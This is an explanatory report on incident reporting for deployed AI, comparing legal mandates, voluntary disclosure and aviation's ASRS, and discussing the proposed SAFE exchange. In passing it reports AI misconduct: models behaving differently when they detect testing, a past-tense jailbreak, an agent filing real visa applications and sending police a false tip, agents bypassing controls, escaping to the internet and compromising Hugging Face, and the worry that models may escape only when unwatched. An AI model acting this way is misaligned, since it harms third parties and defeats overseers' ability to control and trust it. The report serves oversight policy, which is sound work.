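# Mandatory and voluntary reporting on how deployed AI behaves

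## What it means to report on an AI system in use

Post-deployment monitoring of AI means tracking how a system behaves, and what harm it does, after people have started to use it. Developers, and the businesses that build AI into their own services, hold most of the evidence, including logs, complaints and usage figures. Everyone else usually learns of a failure when a company discloses it, a victim sues, or a journalist reports it. Governments that want to know more can require companies to report certain events or offer incentives for voluntary disclosure. Aviation and medicine have used both approaches for decades, but there is very little experience of either with general-purpose AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found only two jurisdictions, China and the European Union, that had adopted reporting mandates for it by July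 2025.

### What testing before release misses

Developers' pre-release tests are useful, but most take place in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real use, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The same input can also produce different outputs, so a system that passes a test once may fail it the next time.

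Tests can miss rare failures partly because they cover far fewer conversations than real use does. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of finding one, while a service that handles ten million conversations a day will produce about ten of them daily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to narrow this gap. The researchers measure the probability that each test query produces a particular unwanted behavior. The highest probabilities in the sample grow predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers can forecast what will happen at up to a thousand times the volume they tested. The method only works for behaviors that someone has already identified.

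Users keep finding uses and phrasings that nobody anticipated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that putting a harmful request into the past tense can be enough to get around a model's safety training. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a partial solution, in which the developer takes de-identified conversations from an earlier deployment, has the new model write the next reply, and checks the replies for misbehavior. This gives the developer a forecast to compare later with real use. The method works least well when the model uses tools, because the simulation then has to reconstruct the files, accounts and other outside conditions that the model would have been acting on.

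The system itself also changes. Vendors update models, and businesses fine-tune them (train them further on their own data). *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, notes that fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken safety features. People also adapt to the system, trusting it more or checking it less. And some models can detect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently afterwards.

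### Who can see what

In a hypothetical case, an electricity company uses an AI agent to process disconnections for unpaid bills. The agent runs on a language model that the company rents from a developer. State rules forbid cutting off households that depend on medical equipment, and the company keeps doctors' letters on file for them. After a routine update to the model, the agent starts to miss letters that arrived as scans. It orders the power cut off to the home of a woman who sleeps with an oxygen concentrator, and she ends up in hospital.

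The developer knows what changed in the update, but not what a disconnection order did to a particular household, and its privacy commitments may stop it from reading or sharing its customers' logs. The electricity company has the account, the letter and the order, but it cannot look inside the model and does not know whether other companies have the same trouble. The clerk who supervises the agent, and is its user in the ordinary sense, sees a queue of completed orders. The woman knows that her power went off, but probably does not know that an AI system was involved. The state regulator does not know about the problem until somebody writes to it.

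Information about a deployed AI system is often split between organizations. In health care, according to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), developers track drift (a gradual change in how a system performs) while the organizations that adopt the product watch for safety problems in clinical work, and their data is hard to combine because it is stored separately. The split is wider for models that anyone can download and run, since the developer may have no contact with the people using them. When one party has a nearly complete record, it is usually the developer or operator. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organization best placed to supply the evidence then also has an interest in what it shows. A legal duty to report does not remove that conflict of interest, because the company still monitors its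 own system.

### From the event to the remedy

Under a reporting rule added to the example, the electricity company must tell the state within 15 days about any event in which an AI system contributed to a hospital admission.

Evidence of the event includes the order, the scanned letter, the model version and the text the agent received. If the company deletes its logs after a week, or never recorded the model version, the evidence needed to find the cause will be missing when someone investigates. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, propose that companies also keep organizational records, such as who approved a change and which safeguards were supposed to be in place.

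Someone then has to notice the mistake. Automated monitors look for anomalies and forbidden content, so a disconnection order that goes through without an error message looks like a success. Here, detection depends on the woman's daughter calling someone about it. Relying on people in this way is not unusual. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Whom people tell also matters. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers with a product problem had reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government agency. The daughter will most likely call the electricity company, not the developer or the state.

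The clerk who takes the call must classify it, and she may have a code for "billing dispute" but none for "AI error". If she picks the billing code, the record won't show an AI error, even though she acted in good faith. The *trigger* is the event or condition that makes a report due, in this case a hospital admission to which an AI system contributed. *Notice* is the point at which the company counts as knowing of the event, which starts its deadline. That might be when the daughter rang, or three weeks later, when an engineer confirmed that the agent had missed the scan. If notice came with the phone call, the report is already overdue, but if it came with the engineer's finding, the company has a reason to put off asking the engineer.

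That same week, a second clerk spots a wrong order against a man on home dialysis and cancels it in time. This is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The fault is the same, and the evidence is better because nobody was hurt and the clerk remembers exactly what she saw. But the rule does not cover near misses. Such a rule can exclude most of the incidents people could learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI.

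Next the company writes its report, probably with a lawyer's help. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that organizations are unsure what liability they take on when they document and share incidents. A cautious company might report only that "a processing error affected one customer". For severe events, Wei and Heim suggest requiring a short notification soon after discovery, which the company later amends with the results of its investigation. Without that amendment, the state may never learn about the scanned letters.

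The report also has to reach the right agency. The utilities regulator understands disconnections, but another office may be responsible for AI. Participants in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report were unsure where to send reports about model behavior, as opposed to ordinary security flaws. For spills and railroad accidents, the US Coast Guard's National Response Center acts as a single point of contact and forwards each report to the agency concerned. Without such a center, three agencies can each receive one report of the same fault and treat it as an isolated mistake.

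Suppose the reports are combined, and the regulator finds six hospital admissions across companies that use the same model, all after the update. That is a *safety signal*, a pattern strong enough to justify investigating a possible hazard but not to prove one. A newspaper story about the first case might have prompted families to complain about events that had been happening all along.

To judge whether the agent has become more dangerous, the regulator also needs the *exposure*, the amount of use in which events could have occurred. If the agent handled 800 accounts with medical letters in March and wrongly cut off four of them, then handled 1,600 in April and cut off six, the count rose by half while the rate fell from 0.5% to about 0.4%. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) warns that a raw count mixes how readily people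 report, how much they use the system, and how often that use does harm. The choice of denominator also matters, because dividing by all disconnections, most of which involve no medical letter, would make the same six errors look negligible.

*Under-reporting* is the share of reportable events that never reach the body that should receive them. If ten hospital admissions met the trigger and the regulator received six reports, under-reporting is 40%. The regulator cannot work this out from its own files, which contain only the six reports, so it needs a second source, such as hospital records. Some fields have good estimates. For example, one study estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with US commercial aircraft were reported. Nobody has a comparable figure for most AI harms, and Mengesha and colleagues say that one of the main problems with incident counts is that people treat missing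 data as an absence of harm.

Finally, somebody has to fix the fault. The developer might correct the model, and the company might require a person to open every attachment before a disconnection. But if the developer repairs the model quietly, other electricity companies will not know to recheck their old orders. And if nobody adds scanned letters to the tests run before the next release, a later update can bring the fault back. Wei and Heim describe a mature cycle in other industries, from investigation to checking whether the remedy worked, and judge that AI does not have one yet.

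### Reports, performance figures, system cards and audits

Companies publish a lot about their systems that is not incident reporting. An incident report covers a particular event and is due when a trigger is met. Gailmard and colleagues contrast such reports with the risk assessments that companies file with financial regulators at regular intervals, where the company has more say over which risks to describe.

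A periodic performance figure has a different use. If the electricity company announces that 99.9% of its April disconnections were correct, that may be true and even reassuring, but the figure doesn't show what happened to the woman with the oxygen concentrator, whose case is in the remaining 0.1%. Neither kind of data can replace the other. Lin and colleagues argue that incident data can be accurate and useful for spotting failures but still give no basis for ranking systems.

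A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe the model's abilities, testing and known risks. The developer writes most of the card before the public has used the model, so the card could not have mentioned the missed letters. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, caution that readers may take pre-release results as assurances of safety.

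In an audit, somebody chooses when to examine a system and what question to answer. An audit can find a fault before anyone gets hurt, which is a clear advantage over incident reporting. In the example, though, it would find the fault only if the auditor thought to try scanned letters. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues for auditing systems after deployment as well as before, because tests alone cannot fully anticipate how a system will behave among real people and other software.

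### Required, public, protected

A reporting system involves separate choices about whether reports are required, whether they are made public, and whether the person or company that reports is protected from punishment. Discussions of reporting often merge these choices, treating "mandatory" as if it meant public and punitive, and "voluntary" as if it meant confidential and safe. But a legislature can require a report and keep it secret, or invite reports and publish every one. Protection can mean a promise to keep the reporter's name confidential, limited immunity from penalties, or both. Gailmard and colleagues sort eleven US reporting systems along these lines, and four of them give an idea of the range.

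| System | Is reporting required? | Are reports public? | Is the reporter protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near Midair Collision System | Yes, for pilots and air traffic controllers | Summaries only | To a limited extent |
| California data breach reporting | Yes, for organizations whose breaches affect Californians | Yes | No |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | No | Only in anonymized form | Yes, including immunity from some penalties |
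| AI Incident Database | No | Yes | No formal protection |

A pilot who nearly hits another aircraft has to file a report, which the public will see only as part of a summary. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, a non-governmental collection of AI failures, and its editors publish the cases they accept.

The main regimes for automated vehicles, medicines and AI models make these choices differently. Under a standing order, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems (ADS), which do all the driving in at least some conditions, or Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report their mileage and their disengagements, which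 are switches from automated to human control. In the United States, pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects after they go on sale, relies on mandatory reports from manufacturers and voluntary ones from doctors and patients. For AI itself, California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act require developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to report severe events called critical safety incidents. The European Union's AI Act has a separate duty to report "serious incidents".

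## The case for requiring reports by law

Supporters of mandatory reporting argue that AI companies often learn of failures first and have commercial reasons to keep quiet. US federal law mostly allows this. Public companies must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material, and all 50 states require notice of certain data breaches. But Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad requirement to disclose dangerous model behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm.

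Politicians in both US parties want to change that. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a reporting bill in June 2026. His office's announcement, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, said the country had had "no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong". In September, two Democratic and two Republican senators proposed disclosure duties that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce (Gold 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). But progress has been slow. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

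### Companies usually know first

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) calls the split in evidence described earlier "detection asymmetry". It argues that the law should require reports because developers see most hazards first but have the least incentive to report them.

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. The model had been told to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, the model found the real one online. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

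Companies can be slow to discover incidents, though. Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticized the delay, but most of it came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a duty to monitor might have helped more than a reporting deadline alone, which would have made little difference.

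The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued for a UK reporting system in 2024. In *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane warned that the government department responsible for AI had no central, up-to-date picture of failures such as wrongly withdrawn benefits or dangerous advice from AI companions. Shane wrote that the government should learn of new harms "not through the news, but through proven processes of incident reporting". The paper cites more than 10,000 incidents that news outlets had recorded since 2014. That count suggests failures are common, but it omits any that journalists did not hear about.

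The Centre proposes starting with the government's own use of AI in public services, where the government itself holds the evidence. The department would then ask regulators and outside experts where the most worrying gaps are, and build its capacity to investigate, perhaps with a pilot database. Ritchie writes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that, for the most powerful models, the UK still relies on sector regulators and on voluntary principles that most frontier developers have accepted.

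Even when the law requires a report, a company's lawyers may write the shortest one it allows. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* raises this problem with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026. Unless later regulations required more, a developer would only have to give the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. Officials would have no power to demand documents. Moran's House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), addresses the problem more directly by requiring a description of the event and any suspected causes, followed by updates, and by letting the Commerce Department subpoena records to check compliance. Officials would at least learn from a bare report that something happened and which company to ask, but that is only useful if they can make the company answer.

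### The company that discloses pays for it

A published account of a failure is close to what economists call a public good. Any developer can learn from it without paying for it or using it up.

Suppose ten developers each discover one serious failure a year. Publishing an account of a failure costs the developer $5 million in lost customers and legal bills, but saves each of the other nine $1 million because they can fix the same fault before it causes trouble. If all ten publish, each loses $5 million and saves $9 million, a net gain of $4 million. But each would gain more by staying silent while the other nine published, so without a legal duty they may all stay silent. These figures leave out the benefit to the public.

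Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, makes a similar argument about safety testing in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*. He imagines a company that tests its model for six months, loses market share to a competitor that tests for three, and then cuts its own testing to three months, then two, then one. Companies do not want to cause harm, he writes, but "a race to market punishes them for being reasonable". The same pressure applies to disclosure. A law that binds every competitor would ease it, which is why the Office of Senator Scott Wiener said in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision* that California's SB 53 would create "a level playing field".

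Even if all competitors must report, disclosure still carries legal risk. As Hoefer points out, a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what a company knew and when. A reporting requirement without legal protection would force companies to take that risk and give them a strong reason to write as little as possible.

Legislators can reduce the risk. Moran's bill would keep a report out of evidence in civil and criminal cases against the developer that filed it, and exempt it from public-records laws. People harmed by the model could still sue, but would need other evidence to prove their case. European aviation rules already combine mandatory reporting with the removal of identifying details and a policy of not punishing honest mistakes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites these rules as a possible model for reporting under the EU's AI Act.

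Under Moran's bill, the public would not see the reports, and government agencies could not use them to regulate the developer, except to respond to a danger or enforce the reporting duty. These protections might lead to franker reports to the Commerce Department, but customers and outside researchers would be no better informed.

### Silence and safety look the same

A company that has published no failures may have had none or may have kept them to itself. Its silence is reassuring only if most companies that have failures report them. If 50 of 100 developers had a serious failure last year and one in ten of those 50 disclosed it, 95 developers would be silent, and 45 of them, or 47%, would have had a failure. That is barely below the 50% chance an outsider would have given any developer before looking. If nine in ten disclosed, 55 developers would be silent, and only five of them, or 9%,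 would have had a failure.

One case from July 2026 shows how much can go undisclosed. AI agents at OpenAI bypassed the company's internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a startup. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, Hugging Face published its account five days before OpenAI did. Merken and Scarcella report that outside researchers have since identified more incidents, which the researchers allege involved OpenAI-linked agents. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called the escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement by the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte.

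A legal duty helps because developers that fail to report risk a penalty. Under Moran's bill, they could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. But the time limit for reporting would start when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that a reportable event has occurred, so a company that monitored less would have less to report. Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products and campaigns for consumers, supports the federal crash-reporting order for automated vehicles but has criticized it for a similar gap.

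Even an honest company that monitors carefully could file no reports because it missed the incidents. If a law requires a report every time a model escapes its test environment, developers have an incentive to train models to stop escaping. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* warns that a model might instead learn to try only when nobody is watching. Reports would then fall because detection had become worse, and a reporting law could not fix that.

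### Two companies with the same failure rate

Alder and Birch are imaginary chatbot companies. Each handles ten million conversations a month, and 100 of those end in a serious failure. Alder publishes 80 of its failures and Birch publishes 10, so an outsider wrongly concludes that Alder's chatbot is eight times as dangerous.

This is selection bias, because the failures outsiders can see are not a fair sample of those that happened. A published count is the number of failures multiplied by the share the company discloses, so an outsider who knows only the count cannot work out either number. The bias can even reverse a ranking, as it does here when Birch has four times as many failures as Alder.

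| Situation | Failures at Alder | Alder discloses | Failures at Birch | Birch discloses | What an outsider concludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally safe, voluntary disclosure | 100 | 80 (80%) | 100 | 10 (10%) | Alder is eight times as dangerous |
| Birch is four times as dangerous, voluntary disclosure | 100 | 80 (80%) | 400 | 40 (10%) | Alder is twice as dangerous |
| Birch is four times as dangerous, legal duty | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 280 (70%) | Birch is about three times as dangerous |

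Customers who trust the voluntary figures will leave Alder for Birch. Alder can win them back by disclosing less. If it cuts the share it discloses from 80% to 40%, its published count halves and it appears safer without having fixed anything.

In the last row, the ranking is correct even though neither company complies fully. A legal duty can therefore be useful without producing complete reports, but it must bring the companies' disclosure rates closer together. If Birch reported only 20% of its failures despite the law, the outsider would see 80 failures at Birch and 90 at Alder, and would again pick the wrong company.

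As the disconnection example showed, incidents can also drop out before anyone decides whether to disclose them. Mengesha and colleagues count six steps between a harm and its entry in a public database, one of which is disclosure. If 80% of incidents got through each step, about 26% would reach the database. If companies disclosed only 10% and the other rates stayed the same, about 3% would. A legal duty to disclose could therefore make a large difference on its own, but it would still miss slow or diffuse harms that nobody had traced to AI.

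Companies could try to agree on a common standard without a law, but it would not bind a company that declined to join. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the developers that have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, found the details of how they use the agreement unclear.

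Using the same incident form isn't enough to make companies' data comparable, because some companies' systems are used more than others. In *AV Safety Data Act*, the Office of Senator Markey calls existing data on autonomous vehicles "woefully incomplete" and proposes monthly reports of miles driven, crashes and sudden braking. The mileage would let regulators calculate rates per mile, and the braking data could reveal dangerous behavior before it leads to a crash.

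Deciding what every company should count is harder for general-purpose AI, and a law might settle on the wrong things too early. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) cautions that the field is still developing its reporting mechanisms and that some could turn out too broad to act on. Sidhu and colleagues note that when its first report is due, a company may not know how many users a failure harmed. They suggest making some fields optional or leaving them for a follow-up report.

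Supporters reply that lawmakers can start with a few triggers and add more later. Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department add new ones by regulation. Adding triggers does make trends harder to interpret, since it raises the number of reports even if nothing has become more dangerous. But *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* argues that today's models misbehave openly, and that training against the misbehavior developers catch will tend to leave the misbehavior they miss. If so, waiting may make the evidence harder to collect.

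### What a duty costs

Companies would have to pay for monitoring, investigations and legal advice, and differing state rules could make them repeat some of the work. The policy analyst Dean Ball argues in a draft federal statute that such differences discourage innovation and especially hurt startups and open-source communities. The Chamber of Commerce, the trade group TechNet and OpenAI opposed SB 53 and asked for a national policy, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. This is more an objection to state laws than to reporting, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors respond to it by proposing a single national standard. They also limit the duty to developers of the most advanced models, which spares most startups the cost but would leave out businesses such as the electricity company in the earlier example.

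Bores points out that Wall Street stayed in New York after the state introduced cybersecurity rules for financial companies in 2017. That is some evidence that reporting duties do not drive an industry away, though it does not show what the rules cost. In the New York State Senate's *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (2025), he and his co-sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, also note that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers decided to follow the European Union's voluntary AI code. The largest companies evidently thought they could manage those requirements, but their decision is little evidence that smaller ones could.

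The public seems to favor mandatory reporting, at least for self-driving cars. In a nationally representative Consumer Reports survey of 2,228 US adults in January 2026, 89% said companies should have to tell regulators about collisions and other incidents that jeopardize safety. The survey doesn't show how much people would pay for this reporting or whether it would make the cars safer.

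## The case for voluntary and confidential disclosure

Two arguments support leaving disclosure to companies and the people who work for them. One is that customers distrust a company that keeps quiet, so companies with good records will publish them and the rest will have to follow. The other is that people who know about a failure will report it, and report it earlier, if nobody punishes them for it. The first argument depends on publicity and the second on confidentiality, so evidence for one does little to support the other.

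### Will customers punish silence?

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the market argument in 1981. Suppose three companies, Cedar, Elm and Fir, sell AI agents that process insurance claims, and each has measured how often its agent makes serious mistakes. Customers who knew the results would pay $90 a month for Cedar's agent, $60 for Elm's and $30 for Fir's. Actual customers know these three values, but not which company's agent has which value.

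If all three companies keep quiet, customers will pay each of them the average, $60. Cedar can gain $30 by publishing its results. Once it does, customers know that the two silent companies are worth $45 on average, so Elm gains $15 by publishing too. Customers can then work out what Fir is worth, and will pay it $30 whether it publishes or not. Through this process, which economists call unraveling, all the information comes out without a law.

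Unraveling works only if disclosure is cheap. If publishing cost each company the equivalent of $20 a month per customer, Cedar would still do it, because it would keep $70 after costs, compared with $60 if it stayed silent. Elm would not, because it would keep only $40 after costs and could get $45 by staying silent alongside Fir. At any cost above $30, even Cedar would stay silent. Disclosing an AI incident can be expensive, since a candid account may help somebody sue.

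Customers must also be able to check what a company publishes, or Fir could claim Cedar's results. They can often confirm that a published incident happened, but they can't confirm that there were no others, which is what a company with a good record would want to prove. An incident report also makes the company look bad, unlike the failure rate that Cedar published. Alder, the imaginary chatbot company that disclosed 80% of its failures, looked worse than its secretive competitor.

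Finally, customers have to know that the company has the information. Suppose there are six companies, two worth $90, two worth $60 and two worth $30, and only one of each pair has measured its failures. The measured companies worth $90 and $60 publish. The four silent companies are the three that never measured, worth $60 on average, and the bad company that did, worth $30. Customers can't tell the four apart, so they will pay any of them $52.50, and the bad company earns $22.50 more than it would if they knew the truth. An AI company can plausibly be unaware of its model's failures. Anthropic took about two months to notice that its model had sent the police a false tip.

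The people harmed may not be customers. The woman whose electricity was cut off in the earlier example did not choose the AI agent and could not have switched to a safer one.

A series of disclosures in July 2026 looked like unraveling. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, and ten days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had attacked real targets during tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). But the series began when Hugging Face, a victim, published its own account, whereas in the economists' model it begins with a company that has good news to share.

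### How pilots report their own mistakes

The argument about punishment has a much longer practical record, mostly from aviation. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling anyone else, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

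The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a voluntary reporting program in 1975. It then asked NASA to receive and analyze the reports, reasoning that people would send more information if the agency that could punish them never saw their names. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 and has become the best-known example of *protected reporting*.

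In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official who holds a commercial pilot's license, describes using it. He was flying in California when another radio call drowned out part of a controller's message. He thought he had permission to enter the busy airspace around a major airport, but the controller had told him to stay out. Nothing bad happened, but another pilot could mishear the same words with another aircraft nearby.

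Anyone can file a report, including controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and drone operators. Pilots file the most, with about 69% of the 8,846 reports NASA received in February 2026. There is no general deadline, but a pilot who wants immunity has to file within 10 days. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the 10 days start when the pilot commits the violation, or when the pilot learns of it or should have learned of it.

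Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and NASA doesn't let them have ongoing jobs with the FAA or an airline. If a report describes a continuing hazard, they can send an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it. They may also phone the reporter with questions, using contact details from a strip at the top of the form. NASA then stamps the strip and mails it back as proof of filing. It keeps no copy of the strip, removes other identifying details from the report and destroys the original.

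The immunity has limits. The FAA can't use the report against the pilot, but if it learns about the violation in another way, for example from a controller, it can still find that the pilot broke the rules. It will then waive the fine or license suspension only if the violation was inadvertent and it has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. Accidents, crimes and violations that reveal a lack of competence get no immunity. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached. The FAA says that NASA has never breached the confidentiality of any other report.

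Anyone can search a database of de-identified reports or read *CALLBACK*, a monthly newsletter that retells some of them. Only about 13% of the reports from 2008 to 2011 went into the database, according to an estimate in *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2012). The program's director, Linda Connell, said that NASA sometimes could not afford to process more.

### Does it work?

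NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually receives more than 10,000. By April 2026 it had received over 2.3 million and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports.

Some alerts have led directly to repairs. After a 2023 alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles International Airport said it would enlarge and move a painted "X" so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for an active area. After another, an FAA office promised to correct a chart that showed the wrong direction for a holding pattern. In a third case, Charlotte's airport already knew about the problem. NASA, which has no power to order repairs, presents all three as successes.

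NASA also says the reports contributed to larger changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from nonessential activities during critical phases of flight. That is plausible, but it is the program's own account. Flying has become safer since 1976 for many reasons, including better aircraft and training, and nobody can say how much of the improvement came from ASRS. NASA calls the number of accidents ASRS has prevented "unknowable".

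Better evidence that protection increases reporting comes from air traffic controllers. In the late 2000s, the FAA introduced a separate program for them, with a labor agreement and new rules for treating their reports confidentially and without punishment. NASA began receiving copies in November 2009. Rosenkrans reports that controllers had sent NASA at most 1,689 reports in any year since 2001. In 2010, NASA received 8,474 through the new program. Connell estimates that controllers' share of all reports rose from about 1% to about 10%.

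Fear of punishment was probably not the whole explanation, because controllers could already report to NASA confidentially. The new program also gave them local committees that investigated and resolved the problems they raised. People may report more when they expect somebody to act on what they say. The figures don't show whether controllers reported sooner, although the 10-day limit on immunity gives pilots a clear reason to report quickly.

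In AI, a lack of legal protection appears to discourage outside researchers from reporting flaws. Longpre and Appel (2025) write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers who find flaws in AI systems don't report them, or tell only one developer when several developers' systems have the same flaw. They blame missing legal protections and the lack of a place to send reports. They propose a standard form, legal language that developers could adopt to protect good-faith research, and a center that would pass each report to every affected company.

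### Why the reports cannot give an accident rate

NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39%. By 2023 the number was back to 106,087. Reports fell in 2020 because the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, leaving fewer flights on which anything could go wrong. The drop therefore doesn't mean that flying became 39% safer that year.

Dividing the number of reports by the number of flights would correct for exposure, but not for changes in people's willingness to report. When controllers began sending several times as many reports, flying had not become several times as dangerous. Several people may also report the same event, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* says that the agency does not verify the reports. People are supposed to report accidents elsewhere. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* says that people have commonly treated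 the database as statistically valid when this is "demonstrably not the case".

NASA also surveyed pilots about safety incidents, which might have avoided relying on whoever chose to write in. But a review concluded that nobody should use the survey's results to measure safety rates or trends (Wood, 2009, *Safety survey yields unreliable data*).

ASRS can still find hazards. One clear report of a confusing taxiway marking is enough to justify an inspection, even if nobody knows how many other pilots it has confused.

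### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On August 4, 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies, proposed a similar system for AI agents called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The alliance had formed a week earlier, after OpenAI's disclosure, and already had more than 120 member organizations. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names ASRS as an example to learn from. The foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, says the system is needed because companies investigate AI security incidents internally and tend not to share what they learn, a problem similar to the one in the TWA 514 case.

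Joining would be voluntary, but members would agree to report certain events. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), these include an AI system accessing someone else's computers without authorization, exposing confidential information, or continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. Members would also report some near misses. Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," and a company could not skip a report because it had believed the agent was in a simulation. That rule would cover cases like Anthropic's in July, when a configuration error left test systems connected to the internet.

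Axios and Cybersecurity Dive describe these deadlines in the draft:

| When | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organizations |
| Within 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible data exposure |
| Within four business days | Send SAFE a confidential report |
| Within 30 days | Publish preliminary findings, subject to security, legal and investigative limits |
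| Within 90 days | Report on progress in fixing the problem |

SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend ways to prevent them. It might also publish tests and detection rules for other companies to use. If a fault in one agent framework let agents escape at four companies, SAFE could notice the pattern even though each company had seen only one case.

The proposal focuses on security. The electricity company's agent had permission to order disconnections and did not break into anything or leak any data, so the harm it did would probably fall outside the triggers that Axios lists.

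SAFE also can't collect reports from companies that don't join. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had not joined the alliance when it published the draft, although the draft followed incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments, so there was no record yet of how it worked in practice.

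### Who would hold the reports?

Accascina supports the idea of SAFE but thinks it lacks an equivalent of NASA. He trusted ASRS because his report went to a public agency that could not punish him and had no commercial interest in the outcome. SAFE would be built around its member organizations, and governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". Whoever runs SAFE will influence what counts as an incident and which lessons become public. He worries that a company's embarrassment could become a reason to withhold findings other people need.

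He does not want the industry to wait for a treaty. He proposes giving public-interest institutions a say in how SAFE classifies incidents and distributes its lessons, without letting them see confidential reports or veto decisions. Lessons from these reports would be public by default, and the company involved could not decide on exceptions alone. He compares SAFE with the organization that manages internet addresses, which the industry led from the late 1990s. He thinks that organization should have had international legitimacy from the start, but it gained it only in 2016.

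The Linux Foundation says that SAFE should have independent governance and that no single vendor should control its findings. The alliance joined the Linux Foundation (2026) in September, which partly answers the concern in Vaughan-Nichols's (2026) *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* about a single company largely directing it. The move doesn't answer Accascina's objection, since the foundation is not a public body.

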